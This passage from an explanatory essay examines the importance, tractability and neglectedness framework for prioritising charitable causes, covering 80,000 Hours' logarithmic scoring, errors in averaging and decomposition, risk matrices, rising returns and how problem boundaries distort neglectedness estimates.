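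How tractable a problem looks also depends on where people draw its boundaries. Fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, so one could describe undernourishment as more than 90% solved, but people naturally treat the part that remains as the whole problem. One reader suspected that this habit makes problems look similarly tractable. Boundaries can also make tractability look very different. If researchers will solve one part of a twenty-year research problem tomorrow, the same work solves all of that part but very little of the whole problem. Kwa answered that the argument doesn't apply in this case, because someone who knows a problem will take twenty years is no longer ignorant of its difficulty.

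That answer is fair, but it makes the claim much narrower. Kwa gives a good reason to distrust an unsupported assertion that one cause is 1,000 times more tractable than another, though specific evidence about what is blocking progress can still justify a difference that large. Even within Kwa's range, tractability can cancel out a hundredfold difference in size.

### Adding up the scores

80,000 Hours turned the equation into tables of points. Two points stand for a factor of ten, so a problem with a neglectedness score of 6 is ten times as neglected as one with a score of 4. Because the scale is logarithmic, assessors can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. This selection from the tables measures scale in healthy years.

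| Points | Scale: healthy years gained annually if solved | Neglectedness: annual spending | Solvability: share a doubling would solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 million | $100,000 or less | – |
| 10 | 10 million | $1 million | – |
| 8 | 1 million | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 100,000 | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 1,000 | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 100 | $100 billion | 0.01% |

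Problem A scores 11.4 for scale, 4 for neglectedness and 6 for solvability, a total of 21.4. Problem B scores 9.4, 8 and 6, a total of 23.4. The two-point gap matches B's tenfold advantage. 80,000 Hours also converts totals back into results. One extra worker saves 100 healthy years annually on a problem with 20 points and 10,000 on a problem with 24. By that conversion, a worker on B saves about 5,000. In the tables, a worker is equivalent to $100,000 a year, so this again comes to $20 per healthy year.

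The full table for scale runs from 0 to 16 and also has columns for income, economic output and the risk of extinction. Preventing a 1% risk of extinction scores 14 points, the same as saving a billion healthy years annually. 80,000 Hours calls such conversions "extremely uncertain" and says they depend heavily on values.

Neglectedness normally counts only the money and people deliberately directed at a problem. Few institutes study how to prevent ageing itself, for example, but a lot of other biomedical research contributes to that goal by accident. Suppose this accidental effort is worth about 99 times the deliberate effort. Leaving it out makes ageing look 100 times more neglected. But doubling the deliberate effort then adds only 1% to the total, so solvability should be about 100 times lower. The two effects cancel, but only if whoever scores solvability takes the accidental effort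 into account.

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when their totals differ by at least four points, a factor of 100. It considers problems close if the gap is three points or less. Some of its scores imply that certain problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but it doesn't believe the true differences are that large, partly because a very high score may contain a mistake.

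### Averages of scores

Adding logarithms is only safe if the assessor averages over uncertain outcomes before taking the logarithms. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* (St Jules, 2020) gives the example of a quantity with a 10% chance of being 1 billion and a 90% chance of being 1 million. Suppose this quantity is the number of healthy years that solving a problem would gain each year. The expected gain is 100.9 million, which scores 12 points. If the assessor instead scores each outcome first, the large one gets 14 points and the small one gets 8, for a weighted average of 8.6. That score corresponds to about 2 million healthy years, so the assessor has understated the expected gain fiftyfold.

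The 3.4 points lost are nearly enough to reverse a ranking that 80,000 Hours would be reasonably confident in. The error always makes long shots score too low, and it grows as the possible outcomes get further apart. If a solvability score is equally likely to be 3 or 5, writing down 4 loses only half a point.

St Jules also warns about multiplying averages when the factors are related. Imagine a problem that is equally likely to be one of two things:

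- large and hard, with 100 million healthy years at stake and 0.1% solved by a doubling
- small and easy, with 1 million healthy years at stake and 10% solved by a doubling

A doubling gains 100,000 healthy years in either case. But multiplying the average scale, 50.5 million, by the average solvability, 5.05%, gives 2.55 million, about 25 times too much. If the large version were the easy one instead, the expected gain would be about 5 million, and multiplying the averages would understate it by about half.

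Wild animal suffering might be an example of the first case. If many more kinds of animal turned out to be sentient, the problem would be bigger, but a given effort might relieve a smaller fraction of it. How powerful advanced AI systems become probably affects both how much is at stake and how hard it is to make them safe.

Nobody has shown that these biases changed an important decision. When a reader asked for a case, St Jules could offer only the neglectedness score for health in poor countries. 80,000 Hours gave it 2 points with annual spending of $300 billion, although its own table gives 0 points at $100 billion. Even that score might be right if much of the money is badly spent. St Jules thought organisations mostly avoided the errors with logarithms and was more worried about individuals working alone. The remedy is to calculate the expected value of the whole product before converting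 it to points. This also catches work that does more harm than good in expectation, because a negative number has no logarithm and so cannot be converted to points.

### Leverage, and effects that last

A small budget is a good sign only if returns diminish. For problems where they don't, MacAskill and colleagues offer another way to split the formula. They define tractability as the average progress per dollar from no progress to a complete solution, and they replace neglectedness with leverage, which is the progress made by the next dollar divided by that average.

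Suppose a problem would take $1 billion to solve, so that $10 million solves 1% of it on average. If the next $10 million would solve 3%, leverage is 3. For Kwa's rubbish heap, leverage is always 1, because the last bag costs as much to remove as the first. For the COVID vaccine, leverage was close to zero when the budget was $1 million, even though so small a budget made the problem look extremely neglected. Leverage can be high in a crowded field if people have overlooked something easy.

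The drawback is that an assessor needs to know the cost of a complete solution, which is often the least certain number. MacAskill and colleagues consider the standard definitions "perfectly sensible" and most intuitive when returns are logarithmic, and they don't say everyone should switch.

Their other framework deals with importance when an effect may last for centuries. It is the formal version of one that MacAskill used in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In the book's version, as Jakob (2022) summarises it in *Visualizations of the significance*, significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency concerns whether it would have come about eventually anyway. In the formal version, contingency is the fraction of the state's duration that is due to the action, and multiplying the three factors gives the value the action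 adds.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a state of affairs that would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. Without any action it would exist in the second and third periods, and the action extends it to all four. Persistence is therefore 4 and contingency is one half. Significance is 4.5, the average value of the two added periods. Multiplying the three factors gives 9, the same as adding the 1 and the 8 directly. The split is useful when people can't list the value of each period but can make a rough guess at each factor. The result can serve as an estimate of importance in the ITN formula.

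Uncertainty could cause the same problem here as it does for related factors in the ITN formula. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this problem by defining significance under uncertainty as the expected value added divided by the expected time added, instead of averaging the ratio over possible outcomes. The same approach corrects the calculation in the example of the large, hard problem and the small, easy one. Dividing the expected gain of 100,000 healthy years by the expected share solved, 5.05%, gives an importance of about 2 million healthy years instead of 50.5 million. Multiplying that importance by 5.05% gives the correct gain of 100,000 healthy years.

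## Does splitting the question into three factors help?

The three-factor formula is correct because its terms cancel, which also led to the main objection to it. In 2019 John Halstead, a researcher at Founders Pledge, argued that anyone who can put numbers on all three factors already knows enough to work out marginal cost-effectiveness, which is what they wanted in the first place. He concluded that effective altruists relied on the framework far too much and should estimate cost-effectiveness directly and in depth for important decisions.

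### Does filling in the formula require the answer?

The objection differs with the definition of tractability. Some people define it as cost-effectiveness itself, which makes the other two criteria redundant. Others define it as how easy it is to make progress on a problem, which Halstead takes to mean the share of the problem that a given sum would solve. Multiplying that share by importance gives the good done per dollar, so neglectedness is no longer needed. A small budget or weak political opposition may help explain why a dollar achieves a lot, but neither is a separate factor.

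Counting the budget again after estimating how much good an extra dollar does can badly distort a comparison. In the invented example, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in problem B as in problem A. If an assessor works this out and then multiplies by a hundred because B's budget is a hundred times smaller, they will conclude that B is a thousand times better.

The formal definition avoids this mistake. It measures what a percentage increase in resources would achieve, so an assessor needs to know the budget to convert percentages into dollars. In *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Michael Plant (2019) defends neglectedness as a separate factor for a similar reason. When returns diminish, an assessor needs to know how much others have already spent as well as the shape of the returns curve. They could ignore the budget only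 if every dollar achieved the same amount.

Halstead objects that the formal version is meant for people who don't know how cost-effective work on a problem is, but that they can't fill it in without knowing. Whether this is right depends on where the figure for tractability comes from. Suppose an assessor knows of a programme that gains a healthy year for $20 in problem B. At that rate, doubling B's $10 million budget would gain 500,000 healthy years, a tenth of the problem, so the assessor puts tractability at 10%. Multiplying the three factors then gives $20 per healthy year, which the assessor already knew. But another assessor might know of no such programme, and guess 10% because doubling the budget has solved about that much of similar problems. Multiplying the factors then gives this assessor a cost-effectiveness estimate they didn't already have.

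A reader of Halstead's post argued that splitting the question helps with technical AI safety research, which looks for ways to make AI systems behave as intended. The reader would struggle to estimate how much good $1,000 would do there, or to tell whether someone else's estimate was sensible. They felt more confident about how good it would be to solve the problem, how much people were spending on it and how much doubling that spending would help, though they thought the last was the hardest. Another reader saw little gain, because guessing the effect of either 10% more money or another $100 requires some idea of what it would cost to make AI safe.

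The second reader is right that the two questions are equivalent once the budget is known. People may still answer one better than the other, and psychologists can test whether they do.

Halstead thought another advantage of direct estimates was that they don't rely on diminishing returns. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft posted on the EA Forum, replies that the formal version of the framework doesn't either. The formula is a case of the chain rule in calculus, which works for curves of any shape, including one where the first dollars go on set-up costs and achieve little. This is true of the equation, but people still assume diminishing returns when they treat a small budget as good news without asking what doubling it would do.

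### When does estimating in parts work?

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether people estimate a quantity more accurately by breaking it into parts. They recruited 280 people through a newspaper at the University of Oregon and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group estimated each quantity as a whole, while the other estimated several components that multiply together to give it. The study covered ten quantities and collected 1,078 estimates. The table shows the typical error as the factor by which an estimate was too high or too low, so a perfect estimate would score 1.

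| Quantity | Estimated as a whole | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
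| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The first six answers are in the millions or billions. Estimating in parts helped with five of them, and the median error across the six fell from about 27-fold to about 8-fold. The last four answers are all under 5,000, and their median error rose from about 3-fold to about 10-fold. MacGregor and Armstrong found a similar pattern when they reanalysed earlier work. In one study, estimating in parts had reduced the typical error for six very large and uncertain quantities from 99-fold to 3-fold.

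They expected the method to work when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. If the estimates of two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. For the question about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total, so the parts were no easier to estimate.

Splitting the question seems likely to help with causes, because few people have any feel for how much good a dollar does and the possible answers span several orders of magnitude. For a disease, an assessor can look up the burden and the spending. Tractability has to be guessed, since nobody publishes figures for what doubling the spending would achieve. If Kwa is right that the tractability of most problems falls within a hundredfold range, a guess from the middle of that range should usually be within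 a factor of ten. An unaided guess about good per dollar could easily be further out.

But direct estimates also break the question into parts. Tan's calculation for soda taxes, for example, multiplied several together. The experiment supports breaking a hard estimate into parts, but it gives no reason to prefer importance, tractability and neglectedness to parts that describe a particular programme. The programme's parts may well be easier to estimate, because researchers can study how a tax changes what people drink, while nobody can run a trial of doubling the world's spending on diabetes.

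Breaking up the estimate also did little to reduce people's overconfidence. Those who worked in parts expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 9% were. Those who estimated the whole expected 39%, and the actual figure was 11%.

### One fact under three headings

The three criteria are especially vulnerable to errors that point the same way. In 2016 Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who wanted people to keep using the framework, warned that a single fact can improve a cause's rating on all three. A neglected problem may also look important, because neglect has left it unsolved, and tractable, because nobody has yet tried the most promising approaches. Most of the case for the cause then rests on its neglect.

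The effect can be large on 80,000 Hours' scale. A cause with a tenth of another's budget should get two extra points for neglectedness. If the assessor also adds two points for importance and two for tractability because of the smaller budget, the cause gains six points and looks a thousand times better.

Wiblin proposed judging each criterion while holding the others fixed. For every cause, an assessor would ask how important the problem would be if nobody were working on it, or how tractable it is compared with equally neglected problems. This suits ratings based on general impressions, but someone using the formal version can use today's figures for all three factors. If neglect has left more of a disease to cure, curing it would do more good, so the larger burden belongs in the calculation. Tractability is easier to get wrong, because an assessor who considers the progress from an extra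 dollar, instead of from a given percentage increase in funding, will count the small budget twice.

The overlap also weakens the argument that a mistake about one criterion won't ruin the conclusion. That argument holds when the evidence for each criterion comes from a different source. If an assessor overlooks a large funder and the apparent neglect influences all three ratings, all three will be wrong.

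### Can anyone judge a problem without judging solutions?

Dickens made a different objection in 2016, that the criteria assess problems while donors generally pay for solutions. He argued that a donor who knows enough about a solution to estimate its marginal impact should do that instead. He still thought the criteria were useful for getting a rough idea of whether a cause was likely to contain strong interventions. He proposed estimating what an intervention had achieved in the past, asking whether the next dollar would do as well, and adjusting for the strength of the evidence. He had used a looser version of this method to choose Raising for Effective Giving, a group that raised money for other charities. To compare causes, he suggested finding promising interventions in each and comparing those.

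Plant doubts that there is another way to compare them. He accepts that people can sometimes reject a whole problem without studying its solutions in detail, and gives three situations in which they can:

- No solution is feasible. Plant suggests gun control in America, where he thinks opposition is too strong for any political campaign to succeed.
- Other people will solve the problem anyway, as when someone is already rescuing a child from a pond.
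- The problem is tiny, which might be true of saving a rare species of beetle.

Each of these relies on just one of the three criteria. Ranking the problems that remain is harder, because the assessor needs numbers for all three. Plant asks where those numbers could come from if not from particular solutions, even if the assessor only weighs them intuitively. He compares this to choosing a holiday. A traveller can rule out a whole country as too expensive, but still has to choose a particular place to visit. On this view, the claim that poverty is a higher priority than climate change means that the best solutions we know of for poverty are more cost-effective than those for climate change.

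One of Wiblin's examples supports Plant. When GiveDirectly was developing and testing cash transfers, success could have changed how others helped the one to two billion people with extremely low incomes, so it made sense to measure importance by their number. Once the idea was well known, extra money mostly paid for more transfers, so Wiblin thought it better to measure importance by how poor the recipients were. The problem was still poverty, but the right measure of its importance depended on what the donor was paying for.

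Plant's argument is less convincing for research. Cotton-Barratt's estimate for nuclear fusion included a guess at the chance of success, but didn't mention any experiment or reactor design. Plant could reply that such a guess must rest on some view of the work physicists are doing, but having that view is very different from evaluating a particular project. A funder that hires a specialist for several years is also paying for grants that nobody has found yet. It needs to know how good those grants are likely to be, and the best intervention it already knows about is only one piece of evidence.

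Plant worries that, in practice, people will discard causes too early. They group possible interventions by cause, look briefly for the best one in each group, reject the causes where they find nothing promising, and then search the rest more carefully. If they missed something valuable in a rejected cause, the method discourages them from looking there again. Plant suspects this is partly why effective altruists overlooked mental health. Direct estimates don't prevent this mistake, because assessors can't estimate the value of an intervention they haven't thought of. The only remedy is to examine more solutions before rejecting a problem, which takes up the time that screening was supposed to save.

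Halstead also thought that when people have no idea what an extra dollar would achieve, they could make progress by looking at two of the criteria, the size of the problem and the money already going to it.

### Founders Pledge's alternative

Halstead's post set out a version of the framework for that situation, which the research team at Founders Pledge had developed. It defines tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar, and treats neglectedness as one influence on it. The assessor works in three steps:

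1. Divide each problem's importance by the resources it receives, and rank the problems by the result.
2. Judge the other influences on tractability, such as political opposition, the incentives to solve the problem and how much coordination a solution requires.
3. Decide whether differences in those influences are large enough to change the ranking.

Problem A has 0.05 healthy years at stake for every dollar people spend on it, and problem B has 0.5. B therefore scores ten times higher on this first step. In the second step, the assessor has to decide whether A would be more than ten times as tractable as B if the two were equally neglected. In Halstead's own example, from clean energy, nuclear power is much more neglected than renewables, which favours it in the first step, but it is arguably more unpopular at any level of funding, which counts against it in the second.

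This version uses the two figures that are easiest to find and openly leaves the rest to judgment. Halstead acknowledged that it assumes diminishing returns and often can't settle which cause is best, but he thought a quick method shouldn't be expected to do more. The reader who had defended the formula for AI safety objected to the second step because it asks people to judge tractability while ignoring how neglected a problem is. They would rather score only importance and tractability, and let neglectedness affect tractability as much as each case warrants.

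Plant objected to the first step in a comment. Suppose that helping any poor person is equally cost-effective, and that a lot of money already goes to reducing poverty as a whole. Plant then treats helping one particular person who currently gets no aid as a cause of its own. Spending on this cause is zero, so dividing its importance by its spending gives infinity. It therefore ranks above every problem that has received any money, even though it is no more cost-effective than helping any other poor person.

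Halstead replied that this was an extreme case, and that economists find price elasticities useful even though they also break down at extremes. He agreed that the framework needs some restrictions on what counts as a problem, but thought people could still meaningfully compare malaria and diabetes by size and neglectedness. That is reasonable for diseases, which doctors defined without any ranking in mind. It helps less with causes that effective altruists have defined themselves, because whoever defines a cause may also hope it will rank highly.

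### Scores against overall judgment

Whichever version people use, they can combine the criteria by a fixed rule or by forming an overall impression. Shulman told GiveWell in 2013 that rules often do better, and a lot of psychological research supports that. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study of graduate students at the University of Oregon. A few years after the students arrived, the faculty rated how well they were doing. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the faculty's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A simple formula that gave equal weight to exam scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. The formula used data on 111 students, but only 23 had committee ratings that could be compared.

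Equal weights also beat the average human judge in the other four studies that Dawes tabulates, which included predicting students' grades (0.60 against 0.33) and distinguishing psychosis from neurosis (0.34 against 0.28). Dawes's explanation is that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining the information. In another study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients would live, but a statistical formula using the features the doctors had recorded did.

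These results are a good reason to rate causes on each criterion separately before combining the ratings. They don't show that the resulting order would be accurate, because the researchers could compare predictions with outcomes, which is rarely possible for causes. Dawes recommends simple formulas even where nobody can measure the outcome, provided that people know whether each factor should raise or lower the score. People don't always know this for neglectedness. For example, a tiny budget was a bad sign for the COVID-19 vaccine.

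The formulas also rescale every variable to have the same spread before adding them up, which would be a mistake for causes. If importance varies by a factor of a million and tractability by a factor of a hundred, equal spreads give tractability far too much influence. 80,000 Hours' points avoid this problem because a point is worth the same on every criterion, but rating each criterion from one to five and adding up the ratings does not.

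Ratings in words have further problems, which researchers have studied in risk matrices, grids that sort hazards into categories of frequency and severity and assign a priority to each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random.

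For example, suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the true risk is frequency times severity. A hazard with frequency 0.7 and severity 0.05 gets a medium rating because it is high on one scale, but its true risk is only 0.035. A hazard with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 gets a low rating because it is low on both, although its true risk is 0.14, four times as large.

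Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in data on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were generally rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The matrix put risks that differed a thousandfold in the same category, but every infection it rated medium was riskier than every infection it rated low. The researchers got the wrong order only when they added made-up infections based on the pattern in the data. They advised people to keep using matrices, but more cautiously. Badly designed matrices may be a more common problem than data that happen to produce wrong rankings. According to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, most of the papers in one review had inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells were less risky than some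 yellow ones.

Importance and neglectedness are probably negatively correlated across causes, as in the case that worried Cox, because large problems tend to attract more money. Imagine that an assessor rates importance as high if a problem causes the loss of more than 10 million healthy years a year, and neglectedness as high if it receives less than $100 million a year. Problems A and B each get one high rating and one low one, so they tie, although a dollar does ten times as much good in B as in A. Problem C causes the loss of 9 million healthy years a year and receives $110 million, so it gets two low ratings and ranks last. But if doubling the spending on any of the three problems would solve 10% of it, an extra $1 million gains about 8,200 healthy years in C and only 5,000 in A. Open Philanthropy's 2015 ratings of "high" and "moderate" were open to this kind of error. An assessor can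 avoid it by keeping the original figures and multiplying them.

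## When do neglectedness and problem boundaries mislead?

Multiplying the original figures only helps if they measure what the assessor thinks they measure. Neglectedness can mislead, even though it looks like the safest of the three criteria because organisations often publish their budgets. A problem may receive little money because nobody has noticed it, or because people tried to solve it and gave up. The size of the budget also depends, as it did for diabetes, on how broadly someone defines the problem.

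### What is a small budget evidence of?

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* starts from an imaginary world in which all donors are well informed and have the same values. They would keep giving to whichever cause did the most good per extra dollar until every funded cause was equally good at the margin. The only causes without money would be those where even the first dollar did less good than that. A newcomer who chose the most neglected cause would therefore be choosing one of the worst.

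At the other extreme, donors give at random, and a small budget is a reason to favor a cause whenever returns diminish. The post describes the range between the two extremes with a simple model in which r dollars do (p + u) × ln(r) of good, where p is the importance and tractability that the assessor can see and u is whatever the assessor has missed. The next dollar does (p + u)/r of good. Suppose two causes look equally promising, but one receives $10 million and the other $1 million. If the money arrived at random, the assessor should expect the next dollar to do ten times as much good in the cause with less funding. If other donors gave more to the better-funded cause because they knew it was three times as promising, the advantage falls to about 3.3 times, and if it was ten times as promising, the advantage disappears.

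The three-factor formula can allow for this if assessors give neglected problems lower solvability scores. But 80,000 Hours' solvability scores were nearly constant at the time of the post, so they offset little of the boost that a small budget gave a problem's total score. The post suggests assuming that neglected problems are less solvable unless there is reason to think otherwise.

It helps to know why others have stayed away. If they care less about the beneficiaries, their absence is not evidence about whether the work would succeed, and in the model the small budget keeps its full value as a signal. *Everything is neglected* suggests a similar rule of thumb: look at whoever is on the edge of one's own circle of moral concern, which for a donor who cares about animals might be shrimp. By contrast, *Neglectedness is not enough* discusses problems where progress would earn academics recognition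 and also serve the interests of the parties involved. If such a problem remains unsolved, it is probably very hard.

Like Halstead, one contributor to the EA Forum sees neglectedness as only a guide to tractability. They often hear people say "but that's not neglected" to reject an idea without examining it. The world spends over $2 trillion on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy supported protein design work that won a Nobel Prize. American politics is crowded too, but effective altruists have funded polling and message-testing that outperformed that of established organisations.

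Another reader answered that every neglected field is part of some larger field that isn't neglected, so good grants within science or politics don't count against the criterion. The reader also imagined that many think tanks and funders were already planning polls about AI safety. Such polls might be important and easy to run, but a donor who paid for one would change little, because someone else would have done it anyway. This is a good reason to find out what others are funding or about to fund, but total spending on American politics is very weak evidence of whether someone else would fund a particular poll.

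### When do returns rise before they fall?

A small budget can also count against a cause because it is too small to achieve anything. *A cause can be too neglected* gives the examples of bait fish and rodents fed to pet snakes, whose welfare hardly anyone works on. The first people to do so have to build up the knowledge themselves, start an organisation staffed by beginners and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. A reader suggested that animal charities could reuse their experience of campaigning against companies. The post's writer doubted it, because bait companies' customers don't worry about animal welfare.

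One critic of 80,000 Hours' framework calls problems "clustered value problems" when nearly all the benefit arrives at the end, as with developing a vaccine or eradicating a disease. If the amount of work is fixed, as with a drug known to cost $1 billion, every hour contributes equally to the result. Other projects have marginal returns that rise and then fall, so their total benefit follows an S-shaped curve. *Concave and convex altruism* compares them to a gold mine, where most of the early effort goes into digging down to the gold, and the last of the gold is hard to extract.

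Here is an invented example, a campaign for a law that would save 100,000 healthy years:

| Total spent on the campaign | Chance that the law passes | Expected healthy years | Gain per extra $1 million since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| $2 million | 5% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| $4 million | 40% | 40,000 | 17,500 |
| $8 million | 60% | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| $16 million | 65% | 65,000 | 625 |

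As with the drug, updating only the budget gives the wrong answer. It implies that a dollar does half as much good at $2 million of spending as at $1 million, when it actually does 3.5 times as much.

Suppose the alternative is a health programme that reliably gains 8,000 healthy years per million dollars. If nobody else will pay for the campaign, a donor with $1 million should choose the health programme, because that amount would achieve nothing if spent on the campaign. A donor with $4 million should fund the campaign, which would gain 40,000 healthy years, compared with 32,000 from the health programme. A donor with $8 million does best by giving half to each. A donor who followed the usual advice to give each dollar where it does the most good at the margin would never start funding the campaign, since its first million achieves nothing.

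A donor with $2 million could do better on average by gambling. Giving the money to the health programme gains 16,000 healthy years, while a fair bet that doubles the money half the time gives an even chance of gaining 40,000, or 20,000 on average. Small donors can avoid the gamble by coordinating, for example through a fundraising platform that returns everyone's money if a project misses its target. A reader of the post about bait fish proposed changing the formula to measure neglectedness and tractability for an investment of the size someone is prepared to make.

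People disagree about how often returns rise. In the comments on *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a defender of the usual assumption cited the falling productivity of research. The post's writer replied that this evidence concerns percentage growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year. For health research, the writer thought donors should care about the number of extra lives saved rather than the percentage improvement. Counting the absolute gain is right for lives, but a chip with a million times as many transistors is probably not a million times as useful.

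The defender also pointed out that very cheap opportunities must run out. If a charity could save lives for $100 each without limit, a trillion dollars would save ten billion people, more than the world's population. Donors who start with the best options and work down will see falling returns across a whole cause, even if some projects within it have rising returns for a while. Rising returns therefore matter most for single projects with a minimum size and for the first donors in a new field.

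Donny Feng argues that increasing returns also apply to some enormous fields. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy, mostly solar, in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng thinks more investment would make other investment in solar more valuable, by lowering costs and encouraging people to build storage and charging stations. But returns can rise and still be low, since a donor's $1 million would add less than 0.0003% to that half-year's investment, and private companies already have a reason to build whatever is profitable. Feng's other example, meat substitutes, is more persuasive, because producers say they need larger factories before costs will fall, and far less money is available to build them.

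### Problems that are drawn too wide

In August 2025 Lizka Vaintrob published a guide to the mistakes people make in quick ITN calculations. Vaintrob finds the framework useful but worries about "conclusion-laundering", in which people use a calculation to turn their existing opinion into a number without adding evidence. Several of the mistakes come from how people define a problem.

The first mistake is to forget that an approach may be able to solve only part of a problem. Vaintrob, for example, doubts that any amount of technical AI safety research could reduce the risk from rogue AI to nearly zero. Suppose an approach can solve at most 5% of a problem, and doubling its budget would solve a tenth of that part. Doubling would then solve 0.5% of the whole problem, so an assessor who assumes the usual 10% overstates the benefit twentyfold. The risk of this mistake is greatest for vast and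 speculative problems, such as how people should divide up the resources of space. People today may be unable to influence the outcome, however many galaxies are at stake.

A second mistake makes a cause look better just by enlarging it. Vaintrob's example begins with a plan to vaccinate 100 people. An assessor then adds 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone, whom nobody can reach, and calls the whole group one problem. The problem is now about 1,000 times as important, but spending on it has hardly changed, because almost nobody was working in the war zone. The assessor knows that the enlarged problem is harder, but reduces tractability only by a factor of 100, based on Kwa's argument that most problems differ in tractability by at most that much. Multiplying by 1,000 and dividing by 100 makes the same grant look ten times better.

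Suppose that people have spent $1,000 so far, and that another $1,000 would vaccinate ten of the original 100:

| | Original problem | Enlarged problem, as assumed | Enlarged problem, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to vaccinate | 100 | 100,100 | 100,100 |
| Money spent so far | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Share a doubling would solve | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| People vaccinated by another $1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

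Tractability actually falls 1,000-fold, which exactly cancels the rise in importance. The mistake is applying Kwa's range to a problem made up mostly of things nobody can do. Kwa excluded problems without a plan of attack, but that exception is easy to miss when a problem has a few tractable parts.

People can do this unintentionally. Vaintrob admits having done so when writing about how to prepare for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would speed up its own development and change the world very quickly. Good preparation can naturally be described as leading to an ideal future, including a fair division of resources beyond Earth, which makes the problem astronomically important even though the work people can do now may affect only a small part of it. Vaintrob still thinks this preparation is more pressing than many of the narrower problems it contains, but mostly for reasons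 other than ITN calculations.

A wide definition is sometimes justified because work on the whole problem reveals strategies that specialists in each part would miss. Vaintrob recommends assessing that work as a separate problem. If the parts have nothing in common, it makes more sense to assess the most promising part. Treating the parts as one problem assumes that new money will go to the best part each time. If donors spread their money at random, progress will be slower than the formula predicts.

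### Which spending counts?

People often define a problem broadly when they measure its importance and narrowly when they measure the spending on it. Vaintrob's example is the field that effective altruists call improving institutional decision-making. An assessor might measure its importance by how much better the world would be if governments and other key institutions made sensible decisions, then measure its neglectedness by counting only the people who use that name for their work. This leaves out everyone else who makes institutions more sensible, so the field looks too neglected unless the assessor lowers its solvability score to match, as with research on ageing.

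A reader saw the same mistake in the claim that companies invest billions in AI while very few people work on AI safety. People who make this claim tend to count only technical researchers who worry about catastrophes, but regulators and engineers who make AI systems reliable also contribute to safety. The reader still thought the technical researchers' work was probably neglected.

Vaintrob suggests deciding which work counts as spending, then defining the problem as what that work could achieve. For the intelligence explosion, the problem might be redefined as understanding the issues it would raise, which is much less important than solving them all. An assessor could instead keep the broad problem and count all the relevant spending, or keep the original importance and neglectedness figures and drastically reduce tractability. Any of these works if the three factors describe the same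 thing.

Even with a consistent definition, people can miss some of the money. They may not know about funders outside their own circle, or about earlier attempts that failed. They may also ignore future spending, which matters when a problem is quickly gaining attention, because others may solve it before it does much harm.

Few assessors can add up all spending on a problem, so they compare part of it, such as American spending in 2023 on farm animals and on wildlife. The comparison misleads if that part is a larger share of one problem's total than of the other's. Suppose the world spends $200 million on each of two problems. If Americans provide $100 million of the first total and $10 million of the second, the second problem looks ten times as neglected from the American figures alone. Partial figures are less likely to mislead when the problems are similar, because the same countries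 and kinds of funder tend to pay for both.

*Everything is neglected* adds that any cause can look underfunded if it is compared with a better-funded one. Work on clean energy looks underfunded next to universities but well funded next to farm animal welfare. Comparing spending with the cost of a complete solution doesn't help either, because nearly every charitable cause falls short of that amount. The post recommends comparing the specific options a donor is choosing between, such as clean energy and food systems, instead of climate change as a whole.

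### Neglected solutions to crowded problems

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes measuring how much money goes to each solution, which can reveal good opportunities inside a crowded problem. For example, funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but very little of that goes to groups such as ALLFED, which studies how to produce food without sunlight. This work could prevent mass starvation if a nuclear winter happened.

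A problem's total budget is an especially poor guide to its neglectedness when other people spend the money badly. The critic who wrote about clustered value looked at Wikipedia's list of 76 British animal charities and found that only four seemed to focus on factory farming, which the critic considered by far their most important possible target in the near term. Some spending also cancels out. Some environmentalists campaign for nuclear power and others against it, so adding their budgets together makes climate change look more crowded than it is in practice.

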